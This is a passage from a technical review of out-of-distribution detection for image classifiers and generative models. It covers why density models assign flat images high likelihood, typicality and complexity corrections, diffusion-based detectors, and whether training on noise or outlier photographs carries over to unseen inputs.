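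In their closest test to pure noise, Postels and colleagues used CIFAR photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including added Gaussian noise, and measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect classifications. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 85.0% for the ensemble, 83.3% for SNGP, 78.2% for an ordinary softmax network and 67.3% for DDU. These results, like Kang and colleagues' results on noisy photographs, provide little evidence about pure noise.

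The constraints may also be looser in practice than in theory. SNGP applies spectral normalisation to convolutions but not to batch normalisation layers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that those layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained ResNets. A residual block containing such a layer may stretch distances by more than the factor of 1 that the guarantee against collapse allows.

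The constraints helped somewhat in later tests. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that they reduced feature collapse, although most of the effect came from the residual connections. They improved OOD detection on simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) rebuilt DUQ with a network whose upper and lower limits hold by design. Trained on Fashion-MNIST, this version classified garments more accurately than the original DUQ and was better at detecting handwritten digits and printed letters.

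## Why models of the data's density also accept some far-away images

A classifier can ignore anything that doesn't help it tell its classes apart, but a generative model has to give a probability to the whole image, including the background. These probabilities must add up to 1, so a model that gives high probability to images of clothing should have little left for anything else. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that researchers widely expected such models to recognise unfamiliar inputs, an idea that goes back at least to Bishop (1994).

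Density models almost always reject uniform noise, as expected, but they often assign a higher likelihood to blank frames and other smooth images than to the training data, which was not expected.

### Digits that score higher than garments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on Fashion-MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that converts an image through reversible steps into an equally long list of numbers, called latents. The latents should look like independent draws from a bell curve. Because the steps are reversible, the network can compute the density of any image exactly.

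The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value, calculated for each image as −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values (784 for Fashion-MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10). Fewer bits per value mean a higher likelihood.

| Test images | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 2.96 | 3.46 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.83 | not tested |
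| House numbers | not tested | 2.39 |
| Random pixels | 8.69 | 15.77 |
| Flat image (black or mid-grey) | 0.34 | 0.59 |

A digit's 784 pixels take about 880 fewer bits to encode than a garment's, so the model gives the digit a density about 2⁸⁸⁰ times as high. An all-black image takes about 2,050 fewer bits than a garment, and an image of random pixels takes about 4,490 more.

Besides Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues found the problem in a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. On CIFAR-10, averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models hardly changed the gap, and stopping training earlier would not have prevented it. The failure is one-sided, though, since a model trained on digits gives garments a lower likelihood than digits, as it should. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported that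 models trained on Fashion-MNIST give digits a higher likelihood than garments.

### Why density models reject uniform noise

A counting argument explains the high cost of random pixels. A grey image with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels has 256⁷⁸⁴, or 2⁶²⁷², possible versions, and uniform noise produces each of them equally often. Suppose a detector accepts every image that costs at most t bits per pixel. Each accepted image then has a probability of at least 2^(−784t), and since the probabilities add up to 1, there can be at most 2^(784t) such images. The share of noise that the detector accepts is therefore at most

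2^(784t) / 2^(784 × 8) = 2^(−784(8 − t))

The average garment image needs only about 3 bits per pixel, but even with a lenient threshold of 7, the detector accepts at most one noise image in 2⁷⁸⁴. So even a poor model can reject uniform noise, as long as its density is properly normalised and it encodes the training data in clearly fewer than 8 bits per pixel. Softmax confidence has no similar limit. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes, not over the images, so its confidence could be close to 1 on every possible image.

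This protection doesn't extend to flat images. There are only 256 flat grey frames, so a model can give all of them a high probability while taking almost none from other images. At 0.34 bits per pixel, the black frame has a probability of roughly 2⁻²⁶⁶. If the other 255 flat frames were just as likely, the model would still generate a flat frame only about once in 2²⁵⁸ samples.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested images between these extremes. They averaged 32-by-32-pixel uniform colour noise over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, then 4 by 4 and so on, and gave the results to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose with block size and was highest when each image was a single colour. With 2-by-2 blocks, only a quarter of the values are independent, so the counting argument shows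 only that the average code length is at least about 2 bits per value. Real CIFAR-10 images take about 3.5 bits per value, so the argument no longer rules out a density model accepting such noise.

### Image complexity and contrast

Serrà and colleagues attribute the problem to image complexity, which they measured by the size of an image file after lossless compression. Images with smaller compressed files tended to get higher likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood ranged from −0.90 to −0.96, so file size accounted for at least 81% of the variation in likelihood. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation was about −0.77, so file size accounted for about 60% of the variation.

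File size alone detected house numbers about as badly as Glow's likelihood did, with an AUROC of 7.7% compared with 8.3%. On this test, a large network trained on CIFAR-10 did almost no better than an ordinary PNG compressor, which was not trained on the dataset.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for the OOD images that such models score as most familiar. Glow's AUROC on photographs of faces fell from 54.2% to 0.1% when they adjusted each photograph's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue to raise its score. They also searched among artificially generated faces and house numbers, and the ones Glow scored highest were blurry and mostly a single colour.

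Nalisnick and colleagues offer a more mathematical account of why low contrast helps. If two datasets have the same mean image, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

½ · Tr( H (Σ_OOD − Σ_ID) )

where H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the mean, Σ_OOD and Σ_ID are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the log density curves downwards around the mean, as it does around the top of a bell curve, the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images and less variance in every colour channel. As Nalisnick and colleagues put it, house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Moving the pixel values of either dataset towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood, as the formula predicts.

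The formula correctly predicts that uniform noise gets a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, but it underestimates the gap. Added over the 1,024 pixel positions, the variance in the red channel is 49.6 for house numbers, 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 85.3 for uniform noise. Depending on the channel, the difference in variance between noise and CIFAR-10 is 1.2 to 4 times the difference between CIFAR-10 and house numbers. In the Glow results above, however, noise took 12.3 more bits per value than CIFAR-10 images, and house numbers took only 1.1 fewer, a ratio of about 11. The comparison is rough because the calculation applies to a restricted version of Glow. The calculation also leaves out correlations between pixels, and the lack of these correlations is what most clearly separates noise from photographs.

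### How a flow predicts neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the problem to these correlations. A flow computes the likelihood of an image x with latents z as

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. In the flows they studied, each layer splits the pixels into two groups, for example like the black and white squares of a chessboard. It leaves one group unchanged and transforms each value x in the other group to

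y = (x + t) · eˢ

where a small network computes t and s from the unchanged group. Every s adds directly to the log-likelihood, so training favours large values. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains of x + t, and large latents have a low density. A layer can therefore use a large s only if −t is a close prediction of the pixel.

Suppose the prediction is typically off by 0.02. The layer can multiply the error by 50, which brings it to about 1 and adds log 50, or 3.9 nats, to the log-likelihood (a nat is 1.44 bits). On uniform noise, even the best prediction is typically off by 0.29. If the layer still multiplies the error by 50, the latent is about 14.5, which lowers the log density by 14.5²/2, or about 105 nats, for a single pixel.

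Black pixels surrounded by black pixels are easy to predict in any dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on Fashion-MNIST predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well, and that the scale term s was largest in the background and in patches of uniform colour. This explains why flat images get high likelihoods and noise gets very low ones.

Flows can also predict pixels using information that earlier layers have stored in other pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothes, with layers that alternately predict the bottom half of an image from the top and the top half from the bottom. The first layer predicted poorly, but the second and third reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. No network trained on clothes could predict the top of a digit from its bottom half alone, so the first layer must have stored information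 about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. When they made the prediction networks narrower, which leaves less room for storing information this way, the flow became better at detecting digits.

Coupling layers can't be the only cause, since PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders don't have them and fail too. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found the worst failures in models with convolutions or coupling layers and milder ones in two flows built from fully connected networks. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix was competitive with the deep models. PixelCNNs also rely on nearby pixels, so the worst models may have local prediction in common.

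### The densest point and typical samples

The high likelihood of flat images may be normal for distributions with many dimensions, rather than a defect of the models. In such distributions, the point of highest density can be nothing like a typical sample.

A sample from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions consists of 784 independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. Each squared draw averages 1, so r² averages 784 and a typical sample lies about √784 = 28 from the centre. The log density is therefore 784/2 = 392 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample, which makes the density about 10¹⁷⁰ times higher. Yet about 95% of samples lie between 26.6 and 29.4 from the centre, and practically none come near it.

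Samples can be rare where the density is high because the region may have very little volume. Compare a thin shell at radius 28 in 784 dimensions with one at radius 14 that is half as thick. The density at radius 14 is about 10¹²⁸ times as high, but the inner shell has only 1/2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the outer shell's volume. A sample is about 10¹⁰⁸ times less likely to land in the inner shell than in the outer one.

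Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that deep models behave in the same way. The all-black frame had the highest density of any image they had tried on a Fashion-MNIST model, but they never saw the model generate one. They propose accepting only inputs from the typical set, whose likelihoods are close to the average. Their test rejects a batch of M images if

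| (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − Ĥ | > ε

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training images and held-out ID images determine ε. Unlike an ordinary likelihood threshold, the test also rejects images that are too likely. The table gives the share of batches it rejected for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, in percent. The letters come from notMNIST, a set of printed letters in many fonts.

| Model and test images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
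|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, garments | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Glow, digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, letters | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, garments | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| PixelCNN, digits | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Large batches help because averaging reveals small differences in likelihood, but a deployed detector usually has to classify one image at a time. The PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as garments, so no batch size would have helped.

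For single images, Serrà and colleagues tried a simple two-sided version with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 96.3% on flat images, 100% on uniform noise and 84.5% on house numbers, but 45.8% on faces. So the two-sided test deals well with the extreme cases and does nothing for OOD images of ordinary complexity. (Serrà and colleagues' comparison with earlier work makes typicality look much worse, at 14% and 42%. Those figures are shares of two-image batches rejected, which the comparison lists among AUROCs.)

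### Is the model wrong, or the test?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typical-set explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. That explanation assumes that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images but are too rare to turn up in samples. Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that sampling from that distribution would never produce a house number. The true density of house numbers would then be zero, and any model that assigns them a high density would be wrong.

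They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. Imagine 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable single sequence is all heads, but the typical set excludes it because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing any one typical sequence with all heads would give a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. This is a fair objection to defining ID as the typical set. It matters less for detection, because rejecting all heads causes almost no false alarms and may catch a faulty coin.

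A model can generate good images and still assign too much probability to OOD images. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 OOD images that should have zero probability. If the model spreads just 1% of its probability evenly over the OOD images, each gets 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, which is slightly more than the 0.99 in a million that each ID image gets. The model still generates an ID image 99 times out of 100, and its average log-likelihood on ID data falls by only 0.01 nats. With fewer OOD images, a smaller error has the same effect. Flat frames are the extreme case, because there are so few of them that lowering their probability would barely improve the average log-likelihood.

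In support of this view, Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, to assign lower density to particular OOD images. The likelihood of ID images stayed high, so the architecture can represent a model without that fault, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. However, the experiment required examples of the OOD images, and they acknowledge that their central assumption, that the true density is zero, is untestable.

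They also prove that no score can detect every kind of OOD input, even with a perfect model. A score reduces an image to one number, and some other distribution of images will produce the same scores. For example, you can slide every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian around its circle of equal density until all the samples lie on a diagonal line, and their likelihoods under the Gaussian will not change.

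Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a different problem. Density depends on the coordinates in which one describes the data. If a reversible function f changes the coordinates, the density changes to

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

where the p on the left is the density in the new coordinates. Density falls wherever f spreads points apart and rises wherever it squeezes them together. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian, one can describe each point by its distance from the centre and a set of angles. The density then depends on distance as r⁷⁸³ · e^(−r²/2), which is zero at the centre and highest at r = √783, or almost exactly 28. The centre has gone from the densest point to the least dense, although neither the data nor the model has changed.

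Some changes of coordinates make the density the same everywhere, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can reject anything. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density-based detector always depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about which coordinates matter. Pixel values are the usual choice, mostly because image files store them.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density in one coordinate system has zero density in all of them. This is correct, but Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere. A standard flow like Glow satisfies that assumption even if the true distribution does not, so its ranking of images by density depends on the coordinates.

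### Likelihood ratios and complexity correction

Dividing one density by another avoids the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. In 2019, Ren and colleagues used such a ratio, training one model on the ID images and another on randomly altered copies, which keep much of the background but lose the objects. A black background is likely under both models, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels. In Serrà and colleagues' comparison, this ratio has an AUROC of 99.7% for distinguishing digits from Fashion-MNIST images and 91.2% for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

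Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with a file compressor. Their score, for which higher values mean OOD, is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where both terms are in bits per pixel value and L(x) is the size of the compressed image. A flat image costs the model few bits, but it costs the compressor few bits too, so it no longer looks unusually familiar. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on flat images rose from 2.4% to 100%, and on house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. The counting argument doesn't apply to such a difference, but the corrected score still separated uniform noise perfectly in every combination of model and compressor.

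The choice of compressor greatly affects detection. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC on digits was 99.7% with the modern format FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. Without digits to test on, an engineer might not have known which to choose.

Newer results are less favourable to these corrections. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested them on models trained with flow matching, a current method in which a network learns to turn random noise gradually into an image. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The complexity correction uses PNG. WAIC, from the 2018 paper of that name, lowers an image's score if its likelihood varies across five separately trained models. The last column is Bomatter and colleagues' method, SITN.

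| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 10.5 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 33.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 49.6 | 42.1 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 67.1 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| House numbers | Faces | 99.9 | 99.5 | 88.4 | 73.6 | 99.6 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 22.4 | 60.9 | 91.0 |
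| Faces | House numbers | 17.9 | 65.6 | 7.7 | 44.9 | 98.6 |

Better generative models still assign most images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The complexity correction improved detection for models trained on CIFAR-10 but worsened it for all the others. WAIC did poorly because its five models disagreed about as much on in-distribution images as on out-of-distribution images.

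### Diffusion models and flow matching

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the likelihoods these models assign and proposed a likelihood ratio to correct for it.

Most diffusion-based detectors have used reconstruction error instead. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it and measure how far the result is from the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows why this can fail even with an ideal denoiser. The average error on OOD images minus the average error on ID images equals the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, plus a penalty, never negative, for using a denoiser built for ID images on OOD images. Suppose the unavoidable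 error is 10 on ID images and 3 on OOD images, and the penalty is 4. The difference is 3 − 10 + 4 = −3, so the OOD images look more familiar. Flat images are probably the easiest to denoise, because the added noise averages out over neighbouring pixels. Uniform noise should be among the hardest, because a denoiser can't tell the image's own randomness from the added noise.

DUO therefore adds a second signal. It shifts the noisy image slightly in random directions and measures how strongly the denoiser's activations respond. Javid and colleagues set the balance between the two signals using only ID images. DUO's AUROC was about 6 points higher than the strongest earlier method's, averaged over 12 pairs of datasets.

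SITN runs a flow-matching model backwards, from image to latents, and examines the latents without computing a likelihood. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian, a point with one coordinate of 28 and 783 zeros has exactly the typical density, so it passes a typicality test, but no random draw would look like that. SITN would catch this point because it checks whether the latents follow a bell curve. It also checks whether the latents are independent by looking for repeating patterns. SITN treats an image as suspicious if either result is unusual compared with those for held-out ID images.

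On photographs with artificial damage, SITN had an average AUROC of 85%, compared with 59% for likelihood. But likelihood detected added Gaussian noise perfectly, while SITN reached 91%. SITN did better where the damage made images simpler, scoring 75% on blurred photographs and 60% on those with altered contrast, compared with 20% and 19% for likelihood.

Constant backgrounds still cause trouble, but now by making images look abnormal rather than normal. Bomatter and colleagues found that large flat patches in an image remained visible in its latents, which then failed the bell-curve check. This happened with ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs as well as OOD images, and they suspect the network's architecture is the cause. They trained only on colour photographs. The problem could be worse on Fashion-MNIST, where nearly every image has a large black background. SITN sets its threshold on ID images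 to keep the rate of false alarms fixed. If most garments had abnormal latents, the threshold would have to be looser, and the detector would miss more OOD images.

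## Does training on noise or other outliers carry over to unseen inputs?

The simplest way to make a classifier reject noise is to train it on noise. Noise is easy to generate and needs no labels, because the target is always equal probability for every class. Hein and colleagues proposed this training alongside their theorem about ReLU networks. The training works almost perfectly on new samples of the same noise, but its effect on other inputs ranges from a large improvement to some harm.

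### CEDA and ACET

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled images. Hein and colleagues add a second term for noise images z:

(1/N) · Σ −log p_yᵢ(xᵢ) + λ · E[ log max over k of p_k(z) ]

Here p_k is the softmax probability of class k, E is the average over noise images, and λ is the weight of the noise term. With ten classes, the logarithm is −0.01 if the classifier is 99% confident and reaches its minimum of −2.30 if the classifier gives each class 10%. Training therefore pushes confidence on noise towards 10%. Hein and colleagues set λ = 1, so half of each batch is smoothed noise.

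They call this version CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation. A second version, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), penalises the worst image near each noise image instead of the noise image itself:

E[ max over u of log max over k of p_k(u) ], with every pixel of u within 0.3 of z

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so ACET takes 40 steps that each change a pixel by up to 0.0075, just enough to cover the distance of 0.3. The later test used 200 steps, so it was a stronger search than in training.

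Both versions reduced average confidence on new samples of smoothed noise to the minimum, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% on CIFAR-100. They differed on adversarial noise. All values are in percent:

| Training data | Confidence on adversarial noise, ordinary | CEDA | ACET | Test error, ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| SVHN | 100.0 | 94.6 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
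| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 1.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.2 |

The CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA rejected all the random noise but accepted 98.3% of the adversarial noise, while the ACET network accepted 0.8%. Low confidence on the sampled images evidently doesn't ensure low confidence on nearby images. The exception is MNIST, where CEDA was enough and did slightly better than ACET. Neither method reduced accuracy much.

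An ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted four-fifths of the smoothed noise, but the same architecture rejected all of it when trained with a loss that required rejection. So the ReLU architecture doesn't force a network to be confident about noise within the normal pixel range. The result fits Li and colleagues' explanation of the original failure better, because nothing in ordinary training makes the network treat noise differently.

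The theorem still applies outside that range, so training can push the confident region further away but cannot remove it. Hein and colleagues again multiplied uniform noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. ACET raised the median factor required from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, but the factor stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

ACET helped more consistently when the enlarged images were clipped back to the valid range. Ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on nearly all of these mostly white images. With ACET, the share of images with such high confidence fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but was still 50.2% on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 result is the most informative because the median factor did not change, so the clipped images were about as white as before. Smoothed noise rarely looks like that,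 so the training had carried over to a different kind of artificial image.

### From noise to other images

Training on smoothed noise also helped with some photographs. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 85.0% to 97.8% with CEDA and 98.1% with ACET. On CIFAR-100 images it fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.0% and 85.2%, and on classrooms and ImageNet photographs it changed by at most 1.4 points. Detection may have improved on house numbers because they are often blurry and have little detail, like smoothed noise. Hein and colleagues note that it is harder to lower confidence on images whose structure resembles the training data.

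Meinke and Hein ran the most direct test for Fashion-MNIST. They trained one ACET network on altered versions of uniform noise and another on altered versions of natural photographs from Tiny Images. The table compares their AUROCs with those of ordinary training and of outlier exposure, which uses the photographs unaltered.

| OOD images | Ordinary | ACET, uniform noise | ACET, photographs | Outlier exposure |
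|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Smoothed noise | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 96.7 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Handwritten letters | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 91.0 | 91.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 |

Training around uniform noise made detection of uniform noise perfect and changed the other results by at most 0.6 points. It didn't even help with smoothed noise. On CIFAR-10, however, the same training appeared to do harm, as the AUROC on house numbers was 82.8%, compared with 95.8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 78.8% with ordinary training to 84.6%. These are single networks, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general ability to reject unfamiliar inputs.

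Outlier exposure had nearly the opposite pattern on Fashion-MNIST. It detected photographs and smoothed noise perfectly but reached only 97.6% on uniform noise, 0.7 points above ordinary training. The training may have carried over to smoothed noise but not uniform noise because smoothed noise, like photographs, has similar neighbouring pixels. The perfect score on photographs is less impressive because the CIFAR images came from Tiny Images. Outlier exposure also raised the classification error from 4.8% to 5.7%.

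The ACET network trained on altered photographs rejected uniform noise perfectly without being trained on it. The alterations may add enough irregular fine detail to make the photographs resemble noise.

Meinke and Hein then searched for confident mistakes around 200 uniform noise images. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC of outlier exposure fell to 35.7%, and every search found an image on which the network's confidence exceeded its median confidence on clothing images. Both ACET networks still scored 100%. On the colour datasets, the ACET network trained around uniform noise scored only 5.4% on SVHN, 35.9% on CIFAR-10 and 14.6% on CIFAR-100, although the searches started from the same kind of noise it had trained on.

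Meinke and Hein attribute this to the shape of the search region. ACET limited how much each pixel could change, whereas the test used a distance that allows larger changes in directions where the training images vary a lot, so the two regions hardly overlap. The network trained around photographs scored at least 95.8% on all three datasets, so the source of the outliers mattered more than whether they matched the starting points of the test.

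### Photographs as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, developed outlier exposure at about the same time as CEDA. For a softmax classifier, the loss on an outlier z is

−(1/K) · Σ log p_k(z)

which is also lowest when all K classes have equal probability. They took ordinary classifiers and trained them a little further with this added loss, using Tiny Images as outliers for the smaller photographs and a very broad version of ImageNet for the larger ones. The CIFAR-10 network's test error hardly changed, going from 5.16% to 5.27%. It was lower still, at 4.26%, when they used outliers from the start of training, which takes longer.

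Their tests included Gaussian noise and two-valued noise, in which every standardised pixel value is −1 or 1. Neither was among the training outliers. They did use uniform noise to help choose the weight of the outlier loss, so it was not fully held out. The table gives AUROCs in percent. (Their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, the reverse of the usual definition.)

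| Training data | Gaussian noise, ordinary | Gaussian noise, outlier exposure | Two-valued noise, ordinary | Two-valued noise, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 79.9 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.7 | 95.7 | 79.4 | 93.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| Places365 | 72.2 | 93.5 | 47.7 | 90.2 |

Training on photographs thus helped the networks detect noise considerably, except for the network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. After outlier exposure, that network detected scenes and house numbers with an AUROC of 99.8%, but it had the most trouble with the two kinds of noise, which are the easiest inputs for a person to detect.

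Part of this failure came from the detection score. Softmax confidence uses only the largest class probability, while the outlier loss pushes all of them toward equal values. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the loss itself as the score, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1% without further training, so the network's outputs already contained most of the information needed to reject that noise.

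The choice of outliers mattered too. Training images with added noise did not help as outliers, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other OOD images. Outliers from a generative network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to only 89.6%, while real photographs raised it to 97.2%. Variety mattered more than quantity. Fifty thousand Tiny Images worked almost as well as a much larger sample. For a CIFAR-10 network, increasing the number of CIFAR-100 outlier classes from 10 to 30 helped considerably, but going beyond 50 hardly helped further.

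When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection improved on the hardest OOD images but became slightly worse on noise.

They also applied outlier exposure to a density model, a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, by training it to give outliers a lower likelihood than training images by a fixed margin. The AUROC on house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%. The model already detected Gaussian noise perfectly, but on two-valued noise the AUROC only rose from 44.2% to 56.5%. This is compatible with the counting argument for uniform noise. There are so few possible two-valued noise images that a model could encode one with 1 bit per value, less than it needs for a photograph, so their likelihood need not be low.

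### A cheap repair or a patch?

Training on noise or other outliers is easy to add and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Hein and colleagues recommend it for image classifiers for these reasons, though they also say that only a change of architecture can remove the underlying problem. Hendrycks and colleagues make the stronger claim that the cues a network learns from varied outliers generalise to kinds of outlier that were not in its training data.

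Critics doubt that any collection of outliers is broad enough to represent unseen inputs. Li and colleagues object that the features separating ID images from one OOD set often don't separate them from another. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors trained this way tend to overfit the differences between particular datasets. *BootOOD* (2025) raises the same concern about coverage and adds that accommodating many kinds of outlier can lower accuracy on the main task.

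*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) includes a simple model that helps reconcile the two positions. Suppose ID inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unseen outliers follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A classifier trained on outliers with mean 4 puts its boundary halfway between the two means, at 2, and misses about 2% of the unseen outliers. If the training outliers instead have mean 10, as very distant noise might, the boundary moves to 5 and the classifier misses about 84% of the unseen outliers.

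The reverse case is harmless if the direction is the same. A boundary at 2 also catches nearly everything around 10, but it accepts nearly everything around −10, so training outliers need to be varied as well as close. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this model, training on outliers spread evenly in all directions at the right distance would leave no errors.

Real networks don't draw such simple boundaries, but an experiment supports the first half of the argument, that noise is a poor source of outliers if the goal is to detect photographs. Mirzaei and colleagues took two existing methods that combine outlier exposure with adversarial training and replaced their outliers, photographs from Tiny ImageNet, with Gaussian noise. The methods became noticeably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

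The evidence on Fashion-MNIST suggests that training on outliers carries over poorly to other kinds of input. A network trained on uniform noise learned to reject uniform noise and little else, and training on photographs barely improved the detection of uniform noise. Charpentier and colleagues' Prior Network, trained on uniform noise between 0 and 1, also still accepted images with unscaled pixels. The results on colour photographs are better, with outlier training greatly improving the detection of noise that the networks had not trained on.

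Training on simulated examples is still sensible for an engineer who expects one particular fault, such as a noisy sensor, but it makes a test on the same kind of input less useful. A detector that accepts uniform noise probably has other flaws, and a detector trained on that noise can pass the test and still have them.

### Rejection classes

One can give outliers their own class instead of lowering confidence on them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this detected OOD images less well than outlier exposure with the ordinary classes. Researchers have recently returned to the idea, but they rarely test whether noise detection carries over.

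In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025) train a classifier with a "garbage" class that at first contains only Gaussian noise. After each pass through the training data, a second network generates images that the classifier assigns to its different classes. Early on, these images look like incoherent noise, so they go into the garbage class for the next pass. A classifier trained this way on Fashion-MNIST put 90.2% of handwritten digits, 87.1% of house numbers and 79.6% of CIFAR-10 images into that class.

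The follow-up, *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025), moves generated images into the garbage class only if the classifier is unusually uncertain about them. It also tests a static garbage class that contains only Gaussian noise. For Fashion-MNIST, the static class caught only 27% to 39% of the images in five other datasets, while the full method caught 85% to 96%, so Gaussian noise alone was a poor substitute for other images. The static class may look worse than a threshold-based detector would, because it catches an image only if "garbage" gets the highest probability.

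TIE applies a second check to images not assigned to the garbage class. With a Mahalanobis score, this check accepted 8.8% of the remaining digits, so about 1.3% of all digits passed both steps. With an uncertainty score based on the class probabilities, it accepted 66.8%. The second result casts doubt on the earlier paper's suggestion that a clear confidence threshold separates ID images from the OOD images that the garbage class misses. Neither paper reports a test on noise, and Gaussian noise would not have been a held-out test for either method.

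*Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) is a weaker test of the idea. It adds a garbage class of images from an unrelated dataset to a five-class X-ray classifier. Precision and recall for that class were perfect, but its test images apparently came from the same dataset. The result shows that the classifier can recognise a known source, but it doesn't show that the classifier would reject a blank or noisy frame.

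### Generated outliers

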